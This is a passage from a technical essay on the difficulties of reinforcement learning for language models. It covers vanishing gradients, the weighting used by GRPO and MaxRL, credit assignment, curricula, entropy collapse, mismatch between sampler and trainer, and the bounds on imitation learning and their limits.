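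A model with one parameter z and a pass rate of σ(z) shows the effect on training time. If z changes at a rate equal to the gradient, maximum likelihood takes about 8 units of time to raise the pass rate from 0.001 to 0.5, and RL takes about 1,013. RL spends nearly nine-tenths of that time getting from 0.001 to 0.01. The calculation uses exact gradients, so sampling noise does not cause the difference.

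Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved a more general result. For any bounded reward, the gradient for a prompt x satisfies

$$\|\nabla_\theta V(x)\| \le 6\,L\,\gamma\;\text{STD}\big[r(x,y)\big]^{2/3}$$

V is the expected reward, L is the length of the answer, γ measures how sensitive the network's outputs are to its parameters, and STD is the standard deviation of the reward over the model's own answers. When all likely answers score about the same, the gradient is close to zero, whether that score is good or bad. For a pass-or-fail reward, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is small when success is rare. In a simplified linear setting, Razin and colleagues show that RL needs time at least on the order of 1/STD², whereas SFT needs only log(1/STD). The one-parameter model follows the same pattern.

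The experiments used GPT-2 and T5-base, which are very small by current standards, on seven text-generation datasets. In three of the datasets, there were many prompts for which the model's answers were all about equally bad. RL changed the scores on these prompts less than on others. On NarrativeQA, a set of questions about stories, the correlation between the initial spread of a prompt's rewards and the later change in its score was 0.48 under RL and 0.05 under SFT.

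Such a correlation could reflect poor exploration. To rule this out, Razin and colleagues used classification tasks with few enough labels to compute the exact gradient, which removes the need to explore. They pretrained each network to spread its probability over several labels per example, then chose a new correct label for each example, sometimes from outside that set. SFT soon reached the maximum reward on all examples. RL did well where the network already gave the new label some probability, but barely progressed on the rest.

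A higher learning rate does not solve the problem, because it also scales up the contribution of easier prompts, which still dominate the shared update.

### Groups with no success in them

In practice RL has to estimate its gradient from a limited number of attempts. GRPO compares the answers within a group, and a group with equal rewards contributes nothing. The chance that a group of G answers contains at least one success is

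$$1 - (1-p)^G$$

The chance that a group of 16 attempts contains at least one success is 14.9% at a pass rate of 1% and 1.6% at a pass rate of 0.1%. A batch of 256 prompts with 16 attempts each requires 4,096 answers. If every prompt has a pass rate of 0.1%, only about four of the 256 groups will contain a success. The answers in the other groups take just as much compute to generate but have no effect on the reward gradient. To give each group an even chance of containing a success, the developer would need about 693 attempts per prompt.

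An average pass rate can hide the problem. If a model always solves one prompt in ten and never solves the other nine, its average is 10%, but the rewards within each group are all equal and the model learns nothing from GRPO. High pass rates also produce groups with no signal. At a pass rate of 99%, all 16 answers are correct in 85% of groups, although by then the model has little left to learn.

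### Giving rare successes more weight

If part of the trouble comes from maximising p rather than log p, a different objective might help. Tajwar, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, propose a method, MaxRL, that approximates maximum likelihood by trial and error. They start from a standard series for the logarithm:

$$\log p = -\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac{(1-p)^k}{k}, \qquad \nabla_\theta \log p = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac{1}{k}\,\nabla_\theta\,\text{pass@}k$$

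The term $(1-p)^k$ is the chance that k attempts all fail, and pass@k is the chance that at least one succeeds. Ordinary RL keeps only the k = 1 term and drops the later ones, which matter most when success is rare.

Tajwar and colleagues found a way to avoid estimating every term separately. REINFORCE adds up the gradients of the successful answers and divides by the number of attempts. With N attempts, dividing by the number of successes instead gives, on average, the sum of the first N terms of the series. The practical version also subtracts a baseline, so an answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by that mean. If one attempt in 16 succeeds, MaxRL gives the successful answer an advantage of 15, compared with 3.9 under GRPO.

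The longer version of *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes each method by the weight it puts on the gradient of a prompt's pass rate. Plain RL has a weight of 1 and exact maximum likelihood a weight of 1/p. For GRPO the weight is $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, or about 32 at a pass rate of 0.1%, but this assumes very large groups. With 16 attempts per prompt, the average weights work out as follows:

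| Pass rate | Plain RL | GRPO | MaxRL | Exact maximum likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 10% | 1 | 2.8 | 7.9 | 10 |
| 1% | 1 | 3.7 | 14.0 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 1 | 3.9 | 14.9 | 1,000 |

MaxRL comes close to maximum likelihood at a pass rate of 10%. At 0.1% it falls far short because most groups contain no success to reweight, and only more attempts can fix this.

Tajwar and colleagues tested this on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, where they could also train by exact maximum likelihood. The RL methods received a reward of 1 for the right category and 0 for any other. REINFORCE made no meaningful progress, even with 1,024 guesses per image. MaxRL improved with more guesses and eventually matched supervised training closely. Both methods used the same task, network and reward, so much of REINFORCE's failure came from its objective. However,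 1,024 random guesses among 1,000 categories will include the right one about 64% of the time. Sampling that many guesses is practical for a classifier, but hardly so when each answer is 10,000 tokens long.

MaxRL also did well where supervised labels were unavailable. Tajwar and colleagues tested it on a million small mazes, after giving the network some supervised training so that its pass rate would not start at zero. MaxRL with 4 attempts per maze beat RLOO with 128, and MaxRL with 16 beat GRPO with 128. RLOO is a version of REINFORCE that uses the mean reward of the other attempts as its baseline. On mathematics, they trained Qwen3 models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters with 16 attempts per problem. MaxRL matched or beat GRPO's single-attempt accuracy on four benchmarks and kept more variety in its answers. So far, MaxRL requires pass-or-fail rewards.

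Heckel, Soltanolkotabi and Thramboulidis (2026) tested similar weights at different starting pass rates in *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. On an arithmetic puzzle, a 3-billion-parameter base model started with a pass rate of about 2.5%. RLOO and GRPO raised it to about 74%, while two schemes that give hard prompts more weight raised it to about 80%. The schemes also beat GRPO on school-level word problems, where their base model started below 2%. In two other set-ups, SFT had already raised the pass rate to between 30% and 40%, and the choice of weights made no notable difference.

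We would expect this pattern if the weights compensate for rare success, but the timing fits less well. In the puzzle experiment, all the methods improved at a similar speed for the first 150 to 200 updates, when success was rarest. The new weights helped only later, on a remaining group of hard prompts. They seem to have helped the model with problems that would otherwise have been neglected, without speeding up its first successes.

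Heckel and colleagues also use groups in which every attempt fails. One of their schemes gives each answer in such a group an advantage of −1, which makes all of them less likely. This update can steer a model away from its usual mistakes, but it contains no information about what to do instead. Tajwar and colleagues discard these groups and report that this works better in their method.

### One score for a long answer

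Even when a group does contain a success, the reward doesn't show which tokens produced it. Working this out is the problem of credit assignment. REINFORCE and GRPO multiply the gradient of every token by the same advantage A:

$$G = A\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The pushes on tokens that don't affect success cancel out over many samples, but not within a single one. The gradients of the tokens' log-probabilities average zero and are uncorrelated, so their variances add. For an advantage of a given size, the noise therefore grows with the square root of the number of tokens.

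Suppose one token out of 10,000 decides whether an answer is correct, and all the tokens are about equally uncertain. The noise is then about 100 times as large as it would be for that token alone, so averaging it away takes about 10,000 times as many answers. Real text is less extreme, because a model is almost certain of many tokens, such as the second half of a long word, and these add little noise. But a long chain of reasoning still contains many choices of wording that don't affect whether it is right.

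A value model would solve this problem if it predicted the expected reward at each point exactly, because irrelevant tokens would then get an advantage of zero. But it has to learn those predictions from the final scores. At a pass rate of 0.1%, a thousand answers contain one success on average, so a value model that predicts failure everywhere is nearly always right.

Developers can estimate values more directly by restarting the policy from a partial answer and counting how often it succeeds, but this takes a lot of compute. Testing 20 points in one answer with 16 continuations each takes 320 continuations, or about as much text as 160 full answers. If success is rare from every point, most of the estimates will still be zero.

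Step-level rewards score intermediate work, so learning does not have to wait for a final result. If the lock had a light beside each switch that showed whether it was set correctly, one random attempt would reveal the whole combination. Few tasks provide this kind of feedback. A proof checker can confirm that a step is valid but not that it helps complete the proof, and most tests of a program can run only when the program is finished. A person or another model can judge the steps instead, but this requires extra labelling or introduces errors that the policy may learn to exploit.

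Partial credit gives a model something to learn from when full solutions are rare, but it can also teach the model to earn partial credit without often solving the whole problem. In *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning*, Agashe, Srinivasa and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write Q, a terse language for financial databases that is scarce in public code. The reward rose with the share of tests a program passed, with a bonus for passing them all. GRPO raised the share of valid programs from 3.1% to 89.1% and the average share of tests passed from 0.3% to 27.3%, but the model fully solved only 5.0% of the problems.

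### Making success less rare

If RL stalls because success is rare, a curriculum, which is a series of tasks ordered from easy to hard, can make early success more common. For the lock, the learner could begin with a single switch and add another each time it succeeds. Once it has learned the earlier switches, a random choice for the new one is right half the time, so it needs about two attempts per switch, or about 40 in all.

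*TorsionNet* (2020), a paper on searching for the shapes of molecules, gives a more cautious bound for a similar lock. With A actions and T steps, a learner that explores at random needs on the order of $AT^3$ samples with a curriculum and $2^T$ without one. For 2 actions and 20 steps, that is 16,000 samples compared with about a million, ignoring constants and logarithms. But somebody has to supply the curriculum's easier tasks, each with its own reward, and what the learner learns from them has to carry over to the harder ones. For AlphaGo Zero, self-play supplied the easier tasks automatically, because its opponent improved at the same rate as it did.

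A developer can also keep the task the same and add help to the prompt. Agashe and colleagues put two solved examples before half of the training prompts at first, then steadily reduce that share to zero. The model still writes its own answers and learns from their rewards. This method beat plain GRPO in all ten combinations of five kinds of puzzle and two 3-billion-parameter models, by 1.3 to 22.3 percentage points. In the Q experiment, the share of problems solved rose from 5.0% to 26.3%.

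The largest gain on the puzzles was in sorting words alphabetically, where the trained Qwen model's accuracy rose from 53.3% to 75.7%. Before any training, the examples raised its pass rate on that task from 1.3% to 8.7%. If every prompt had the average pass rate, the chance of at least one success in a group of 16 attempts would have risen from 19% to 77%. The other tasks follow this pattern only loosely. On one puzzle about transforming rows of numbers, the examples lowered the same model's initial pass rate, but training with them still helped.

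Agashe and colleagues overstate when they call the method algorithm-agnostic. When RLOO replaced GRPO, the method raised accuracy by 26 to 47 points on three puzzles but lowered it on the other two, including a drop from 8.7% to 1.7% on a puzzle about manipulating matrices. Including examples in too many prompts at the start of training also reduced the benefit, perhaps because the model explored less on its own.

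The examples in that study included reasoning written by a stronger model, GPT-5.2. In *Adaptive Ability Decomposing for Unlocking Large Reasoning Model Effective Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Qin and colleagues (2026) generate hints without a stronger model. They first use RL to train a model to break problems into smaller questions, rewarding it when at least one of several attempts using those questions succeeds. A second model, the reasoner, then practises on the original problems. When its average reward on a problem is too low, it tries again with the smaller questions as hints. It is then trained to produce the resulting correct answers without seeing the hints. They found that specific hints were better at improving the accuracy of a single attempt, while abstract hints were better at raising the chance that at least one of several attempts would succeed.

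The most common remedy is to start with demonstrations. Razin and colleagues found that higher learning rates, more random sampling and a bonus for varied output did not overcome vanishing gradients, but a short period of SFT did. On NarrativeQA, they used demonstrations for only 1% of the prompts and 40% of the usual number of SFT updates, and RL then reached 96% of the reward it achieved after full SFT. So few demonstrations can hardly have taught the model everything it needed for the task, but they made good answers common enough for RL to learn the rest.

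RLHF already includes this remedy, since it normally starts from a model trained with SFT. Its reward model also gives almost every answer a different score, so the answers in a group rarely tie. Rare success should therefore be much less of a problem in RLHF than in RL with a pass-or-fail check. Yet Rafailov and colleagues called RLHF complex and often unstable, so RL must have some further difficulty that remains when success is common.

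## The case that the difficulty lies in training on data the model itself produces

Unlike DPO, RLHF trains on answers that the model generates during training, and many researchers think this is the main difficulty of RL. Because the data change with the model, a mistake in the model also creates a flaw in the data it would need to correct that mistake.

### Optimising the data as well as the policy

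Eysenbach, Kumar and Gupta (2020) put this idea into mathematical form in *Reinforcement learning is supervised learning on optimized data*. They introduce a second distribution, q, over episodes τ, which stands for the training data. If no reward R is negative, Jensen's inequality gives a lower bound on the logarithm of the expected reward:

$$\log J(\theta) = \log \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim q}\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(\tau)\,R(\tau)}{q(\tau)}\right] \ge \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim q}\big[\log R(\tau)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q \,\|\, \pi_\theta\big)$$

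An algorithm can raise the right-hand side by changing either the policy $\pi_\theta$ or the data distribution q. With q fixed, the only part that depends on θ is the average of $\log \pi_\theta(\tau)$ over q, so the best step is to imitate the episodes in q, as in SFT. With the policy fixed, the best q gives each episode a probability proportional to $\pi_\theta(\tau)R(\tau)$. For a pass-or-fail reward, this q contains only the policy's own successful episodes.

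Imitating good data is easier than finding it. To find it, an algorithm might run a noisy version of the policy and keep the best tenth of its episodes, or give more weight to old episodes that earned more reward. If it has many tasks to learn, it can also relabel failed attempts as successes at other tasks. A robot that misses its target has still shown how to reach the place it ended up. Similarly, 418 is the wrong answer to 17 × 24 but the right answer to 22 × 19.

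Eysenbach and colleagues add in a footnote that repeated supervised learning may be less stable than supervised learning on a fixed data set. RL could therefore be unstable even if every update were ordinary SFT.

### How one bad update leads to the next

Suppose the imaginary multiplication model has improved and now assigns probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9 to the three digits of 408. Its pass rate is 65%, so success is no longer rare. If an update then takes too large a step and halves all three probabilities, the pass rate drops to 8%.

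After a bad update under SFT, the loss on the demonstration rises from 0.43 to 2.51. The demonstration is still in the data set, so the next update pushes the model harder towards 408. Under GRPO with eight attempts per prompt, the share of groups that contain both right and wrong answers falls from 97% to 49%. The other groups provide no learning signal, so the model has less to learn from when it needs to recover. Another bad update would reduce the signal further, and PPO's clipping is meant to prevent such updates.

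The data can also deteriorate even when no update is bad. Suppose the prompt asks for a prime number between 20 and 30, and the model answers 23 with probability 0.3, 29 with probability 0.1 and 27, which is wrong, with probability 0.6. If each answer has its own adjustable score, the exact policy gradient raises that score in proportion to π(y)(r − J), which is 0.18 for 23 and 0.06 for 29, so the score for 23 rises three times as fast. By the time the pass rate reaches 99%, the model answers 23 about 95% of the time and 29 about 4% of the time, so a ratio of 3 to 1 has become 24 to 1. SFT on a fixed set of correct answers in the original proportions would have kept the ratio at 3 to 1.

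Entropy measures this variety:

$$H(\pi) = -\sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\log_2 \pi(y \mid x)$$

In the example, the policy's entropy falls from 1.30 bits to 0.32. Researchers call a severe fall entropy collapse. The fall does no harm on this prompt, but it would if the rarer answer used a method that also worked on harder problems. A group of 16 attempts would have included the rarer answer 81% of the time at the start and only 48% of the time at the end. A collapsed policy also tends to give the same answer throughout a group, and then all the advantages are zero. To limit the fall, developers can add an entropy bonus to the reward or penalise drift from the starting model. Some raise PPO's upper clipping limit, because a limit of 1.2 times the previous probability lets a token at 1% reach only 1.2% in one round but hardly restrains one already at 90%.

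*Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet* (Irpan, 2018) gives an example of this loop in a simulated two-legged robot, which learned to move forward while lying on its back. Irpan guesses that falling forward at first earned more reward than standing still, so the policy soon fell forward every time. A sudden burst of force then produced a backflip, which earned slightly more. Once the policy reliably landed on its back, learning to move in that position was easier than learning to stand up and run. At each stage, most of the data the policy collected came from its latest behaviour.

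### Seeds and settings

Early work with neural networks shows how sensitive this process is. A training run makes many random choices, such as the network's initial parameters and the actions it samples, and a number called the seed fixes them. Irpan used ten different seeds to train a policy to balance a pendulum, and three of the runs failed even after he had fixed all his bugs. He also cites a published result on the running robot in which about a quarter of the runs earned almost no reward. Reproducing one algorithm took him six weeks instead of the two or three he had expected, partly because he couldn't tell a bug from an unlucky seed.

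Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) studied the problem systematically in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*. They ran one algorithm, TRPO (a forerunner of PPO), ten times on the running robot with identical settings and different seeds, then averaged the runs in two groups of five. The two learning curves looked as if they came from different algorithms (t = −9.09, p = 0.0016). There are 126 ways to split ten runs into two groups of five, so someone looking for a striking split will probably find one. But a researcher who runs only five seeds gets one such group and cannot know which. According to *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), every deep RL paper that Henderson and colleagues reviewed used five seeds or fewer.

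Settings that seem minor mattered as much. On a hopping robot, PPO scored 2,790 when its policy network had two layers of 64 units and 61 when it had layers of 400 and 300 units. On the running robot, three published implementations of TRPO scored 1,939, 834 and 205 with the same default network. Henderson and colleagues report a possible cause for the PPO result. With the larger network, each update changed the policy about 34 times as much, measured by KL divergence, so the clipping range that suited the small network no longer kept the updates small.

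Irpan attributes the sensitivity to collecting data during training and using a single number as supervision. A policy that finds good examples early improves quickly and collects more of them. Otherwise, training increasingly reinforces its current behaviour as if nothing else would work. Rare success could explain part of the sensitivity, but not in the pendulum task, where the reward rises steadily as the pendulum nears the vertical. The algorithm used there, unlike GRPO, also learned partly from its own estimates of future reward, which could have contributed.

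The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still gives the usual advice to run several random seeds, and warns that a good result from one lucky seed is not evidence.

### When the sampler and the trainer disagree

Language models start RL with far more skill than these robots had, yet their training runs can still collapse. Much of the research in 2025 and 2026 has traced these collapses to a difference between the policy that generates the answers and the policy that is trained on them.

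The REINFORCE formula assumes that the model generating the answers is the same as the model being trained. In practice, one program generates the answers, using methods optimised for speed, and another computes the gradients. Even with identical parameters, the two programs round their calculations differently, so they assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. To avoid idle processors, many systems also let the first program keep generating answers with old parameters while the second updates them, so the answers come from an outdated version of the model.

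The mismatch also causes a problem with the baseline. When the answers come from another policy, $\nabla \log \pi$ no longer averages to zero, so subtracting the baseline changes the average update.

Importance weighting is the standard correction. If μ is the policy that wrote the answers and π is the policy in training, then for any quantity f

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[f(y)\big] = \sum_y \mu(y)\,\frac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)}\,f(y) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)}\,f(y)\right]$$

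An answer that π is twice as likely to write as μ counts double. This correction is exact on average, but individual weights can be very large because the ratio for a whole answer is the product of the ratios for its tokens. If π gives each of an answer's 1,000 tokens 1.01 times the probability that μ did, the answer's weight is $1.01^{1000}$, or about 21,000. In a batch of 512 answers whose other weights are close to 1, this answer would have about 41 times the weight of all the others combined.

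Real differences go in both directions and partly cancel. If they were independent and typically about 1% per token, two-thirds of 1,000-token answers would have weights between 0.7 and 1.3. But the spread grows with length. At 10,000 tokens, a weighted batch would be only as informative as about 37% as many equally weighted answers (its effective sample size).

A common remedy is to cap the weights. Suppose the current policy gives a correct answer 20% of the time, but the sampler gave it only 1% of the time, and every other answer earns 0. The correct answer has a weight of 20, so each sample contributes 20 with probability 0.01 and 0 otherwise. This gives the correct average of 0.2, but the standard deviation is 2.0. Capping the weight at 3 reduces the standard deviation to 0.3, but also reduces the average to 0.03, an error that more samples will not correct. Here the capped estimate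 has the smaller squared error on average up to about 130 samples, and the uncapped estimate is better beyond that. Clipping in PPO and GRPO similarly limits the influence of extreme ratios but loses part of the true gradient.

### Fixes for language models

*Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (2025) introduced GSPO, which replaces the product of the token ratios with their geometric mean, so the answer with a weight of 21,000 gets a weight of 1.01. GSPO then clips or keeps the whole answer, whereas GRPO clips token by token. The geometric mean is not the true importance weight, so GSPO also introduces some bias to gain stability.

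The weights may not be what makes GSPO work. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) trained a 30-billion-parameter model with and without them and got nearly the same learning curves, which suggests that GSPO's benefit comes mostly from clipping. GSPO also often needs narrow clipping limits, which can slow learning, according to *Orchestrating Tokens and Sequences* (2026), and *HISPO* (2026) criticises it for treating a long chain of reasoning as one unit.

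A simpler fix is to reduce the rounding errors. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares two 16-bit number formats. BF16, the usual choice, covers a huge range of values but represents them coarsely. The next number it can store after 1 is about 1.008, compared with about 1.001 for FP16. Using FP16 made the mismatch between the probabilities that the sampler and the trainer gave to whole answers about 24 times smaller.

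Their test of RL methods removed the difficulties that earlier explanations emphasise. They took a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model and kept only the 1,460 mathematics problems that it solved in between 20% and 80% of its attempts. Success was common from the start, and each reward carried close to the maximum of one bit of information. A sound method should have brought the model to nearly 100% on these problems. With BF16, GRPO peaked at 73% in one software framework and 84% in another, then collapsed. Adding a capped importance weight for each token raised the peaks to 82% and 88% but did not prevent the collapse. A version that weighted whole answers and discarded those with a weight above 3 was stable but slow, and reached 95%. With FP16, even a basic policy gradient with importance weights reached 99%, and the choice of method made hardly any difference.

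Precision made little difference when the model was only answering questions, so the harm came from training. Neither rare success nor a shortage of information explains the collapse, because the runs in both formats used the same problems, rewards and starting model. However, Qi and colleagues go too far in calling precision the root cause. *Reformulate LLM Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Training under Black-box Discrepancy* (2026) attributes the mismatch as much to differences in low-level code and in how the work is divided among processors as to precision. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) used a system in which the two programs agree exactly as its baseline, and independently found that the mismatch alone is a significant trigger of collapse.

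Better rounding does not reduce the error from stale samples. Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, separate this error from rounding error by computing a third probability for each token, using the trainer's program with the sampler's old parameters. They trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model on arithmetic puzzles for 40 updates. In one set-up, the sampler stored its numbers in a coarse 8-bit format, and its error stayed near 0.02 per token, in natural logarithms. In another, the sampler kept its initial parameters throughout, and its error grew about a hundredfold.

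The corrections they compared include score centring, which subtracts the average of $\nabla \log \pi$ under the sampler and so removes the push from the baseline. The model solved 8.2% of test puzzles before training and 46.5% after training on fresh, accurate samples. With the flawed samplers it solved the following percentages:

| Correction | Coarse sampler | Stale sampler |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.4 | 0.2 |
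| Capped importance weights | 43.2 | 20.9 |
| Score centring | 46.5 | 12.2 |
| Both | 46.0 | 32.0 |

Centring undid the damage from rounding error, but no correction undid the damage from stale samples. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to a feedback loop. Rounding error is about the same size at every update, whereas staleness biases the update, which moves the trainer further from the sampler and makes the next update more biased. Importance weights interrupt the loop only while they are similar in size. On a 1.7-billion-parameter model, they stopped working at the eleventh update, when the effective sample size fell below half the batch. Li and colleagues therefore copy the trainer's parameters to the sampler whenever the effective sample size falls that low. On the larger model, this prevented collapses that clipping alone did not. The experiments show the loop in isolation,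 although they were short, used small models, and left the sampler unchanged for 40 updates, which few real systems would do.

Older game-playing agents often learned well from large stores of old episodes. Language models may be less able to learn from old data because pretraining has already tuned them so finely that a small systematic error does more harm than random noise. Training can still be stable, since a 2025 recipe called ScaleRL made the results of large runs predictable from their earlier stages.

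### What fixed demonstrations leave out

Fixed data are stable, but expert demonstrations cover only the situations that experts get into. A model that makes a mistake may end up in a situation that no demonstration covers, where it is more likely to make another. For example, if a model starts its answer to 17 × 24 with 41, it has learned nothing from the demonstration 408 about how to continue.

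Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate a bound on this effect that Ross and Bagnell had proved earlier. Let C be the expected total cost of an episode of T steps, with a cost between 0 and 1 per step. If a policy π departs from the expert π\* with probability ε per step, measured in the situations that the expert meets, then

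$$C(\pi) \le C(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon$$

The chance of at least one error is at most Tε, and after an error the policy might incur the full cost at each of up to T steps, so the extra cost is at most T²ε. With T = 100 and ε = 0.001, it can be as high as 10. The extra cost does grow quadratically with T on some tasks, so the bound cannot be improved in general.

If the error rate is ε in the situations that the learner itself gets into, the bound becomes

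$$C(\pi) \le C(\pi^*) + uT\varepsilon$$

Here u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. With u = 1, the extra cost in the example is at most 0.1, a hundredth of the earlier figure. This comparison overstates the advantage a little, because an error rate of 0.001 may be harder to achieve in the learner's situations than in the expert's. The advantage disappears if a single error can ruin the rest of the episode, because u is then as large as T.

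To achieve the lower bound, Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". The first policy learns from expert episodes. It then acts by itself, and the expert labels each situation it reaches with the right action. DAgger adds these labels to the data, trains a new policy on everything collected so far, and repeats. Swamy (2026) makes the same case for interaction in his thesis, *Efficient Interactive Learning*. Offline data do not cover the situations that small errors lead to, but a learner that acts for itself, as RL learners normally do, can sample them.

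DAgger also shows that self-produced data need not make training unstable. Its data depend on the policy too, but old examples stay in the data set and the expert supplies a correct action for every new one. On-policy distillation likewise trains on the student's own answers and needs far fewer updates than RL. RL, by contrast, usually discards old episodes, and its reward measures only how well the policy's own actions did. The difficulty therefore seems to come more from combining weak supervision with data that change with the policy than from the changing data alone.

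The penalty for fixed demonstrations is also smaller than the quadratic bound suggests. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, prove that it need not grow with the length of the episode at all. For an expert who always acts the same way in a given situation, n demonstrations guarantee with probability 1 − δ that

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \le \frac{8R\,\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

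J is again the expected reward, $\hat\pi$ is the learned policy, R is the largest possible total reward and |Π| is the number of policies the model could represent. The episode length, T, does not appear in the bound. With a pass-or-fail reward, a million possible policies and 10,000 demonstrations, the shortfall is at most 1.4 percentage points with 95% confidence, whether episodes have 100 steps or 10,000.

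The older argument bounds the error at each step and then multiplies by the number of steps. Foster, Block and Misra instead consider whole episodes. They show that the logarithmic loss, which SFT uses, directly controls the chance that the learner and expert differ anywhere in an episode, and errors can compound only if they differ.

The result requires that training use the logarithmic loss, that the model be able to represent the expert exactly, that the same parameters serve at every step, and that the total reward not grow with the length of the episode. SFT on a task with a pass-or-fail reward meets all of these conditions, except perhaps that the model can represent the expert exactly. Under these conditions, letting the learner consult the expert as it acts can't generally reduce the shortfall of a policy trained on fixed demonstrations. In experiments with a walking robot and an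 Atari game, longer episodes did not increase the shortfall. The results for text generation were similar but less clear-cut.

When experts do not always answer in the same way, as is true of people who write demonstrations, Foster, Block and Misra prove a weaker guarantee: the shortfall shrinks with $1/\sqrt{n}$ instead of $1/n$. Halving it can therefore take four times as many demonstrations, although length still makes no difference if the total reward is bounded. If the reward accumulates at each step, the number of demonstrations needed can grow with the square of the length. And if the model cannot represent the expert, as may happen when a small model imitates a much larger one, its errors may take it into situations that no number of demonstrations would cover. All these guarantees, including DAgger's, limit how far the learner falls short of the expert, so even when they hold, they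 ensure only a policy about as good as the expert's.

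## The case that only reward can take a model past its teachers

Many researchers put up with the difficulty of RL mainly because people's abilities limit what a model can learn from demonstrations and rankings, but not what it can learn from a reward computed from the outcome of an attempt.

### The ceiling argument

Let J be the expected reward when the outcome itself decides the score, $\pi_E$ the combined policy of the people who write the demonstrations, and Π the set of policies the model can represent. The argument then has four premises:

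1. With unlimited demonstrations, SFT converges on the demonstrators' policy, and so on their average reward, $J(\pi_E)$.
2. With unlimited comparisons, training on rankings converges on the answers that judges rate highest. It cannot separate answers that the judges cannot tell apart.
3. A reward computed from the outcome does not depend on what any person can do or recognise. The best achievable reward is $J^* = \max_{\pi \in \Pi} J(\pi)$.
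4. The model can represent the demonstrators' policy, so Π contains $\pi_E$.

It follows that $J^* \ge J(\pi_E)$. The best achievable reward is also at least as high as that of any policy that could be learned from rankings, because those policies are in Π.

The first premise follows from the SFT loss, which splits into two parts when the data are unlimited:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_E}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = H(\pi_E) + \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_E \,\|\, \pi_\theta\big)$$

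Training cannot change the entropy of the demonstrators' answers, $H(\pi_E)$. The second part of the loss reaches its minimum, zero, when the model's policy equals the demonstrators' policy, and the model then makes their mistakes as often as they do. Imitators can sometimes beat their teachers, for example by always giving the most common answer, but nothing in the loss favours this.

For the second premise, suppose the judges cannot multiply and choose between 408 and 418 by tossing a coin. A reward model fitted to their choices gives both answers the same score. The formula for the best RLHF policy then multiplies both probabilities by the same factor, so a model that wrote 418 three times as often as 408 before training will still do so afterwards.

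The conclusion is only "at least as good", and the two sides are equal on a task that people already do perfectly. It also applies to the best possible policy, which an actual RL run may never come near.

### Headroom and shortfall

A simple identity connects the ceiling argument to the difficulty of optimisation. Let $J_H$ be the reward of the policy trained on human-derived targets (demonstrations or rankings) and $J_{RL}$ the reward that an actual RL run reaches. Then

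$$J_{RL} - J_H = \underbrace{(J^* - J_H)}_{\text{headroom}} - \underbrace{(J^* - J_{RL})}_{\text{optimisation shortfall}}$$

Headroom is how much more reward the best achievable policy would get than the human-derived policy. The optimisation shortfall is how much less reward the RL run gets than that best policy. RL does better than the human-derived policy when the headroom is larger than the shortfall.

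Suppose an expert succeeds 60% of the time, a model imitates the expert exactly, and the best achievable policy would succeed 95% of the time. The headroom is 35 percentage points. An RL run that reaches 85% has a shortfall of 10 points and does better than imitation by 25. A run that stalls at 40% has a shortfall of 55 points and does worse than imitation by 20. The last row of the table shows that even the better run does worse than imitation if the expert is good enough.

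| Expert's success rate | Headroom | RL run reaches | Shortfall | RL's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 35 | 85% | 10 | +25 |
| 60% | 35 | 40% | 55 | −20 |
| 90% | 5 | 85% | 10 | −5 |

Since J\* cancels out, anyone who has trained both policies can compare them without knowing the best achievable reward. The identity also separates two disputes that are easy to confuse. The ceiling argument concerns only headroom. Scarce information, rare success and self-produced data affect the shortfall, as does the amount of computing the developer can afford. A task with plenty of headroom can therefore still be a poor choice for RL, because the shortfall may also be large.

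### Go without human games

Go allows an unusually direct comparison because Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, trained the same network from demonstrations and from reward. The network takes a board position and returns a probability for each move and a prediction of the winner. One copy learned to predict the human player's move in a database of amateur games. The other, AlphaGo Zero, started with random moves and learned only from games against itself, playing 4.9 million of them in about three days.

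The human-trained network was better at predicting human moves, but AlphaGo Zero became the stronger player. On a set of professional games, the human-trained network gave the highest probability to the professional's move in 54.3% of positions, compared with 49.0% for AlphaGo Zero. AlphaGo Zero took less than 24 hours of training to overtake a similar player that used the human-trained network. A larger AlphaGo Zero network, trained for 40 days, still predicted only 51.3% of the professionals' moves.

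The two networks also predicted who would win the professional games. AlphaGo Zero has the smaller error in the results table, 0.177 against 0.207, although Silver and colleagues write in the text that the network trained on human games did better. They trained that network with only a hundredth of the usual weight on predicting the winner, to stop it from memorising results, so this comparison is less fair than the one for moves.

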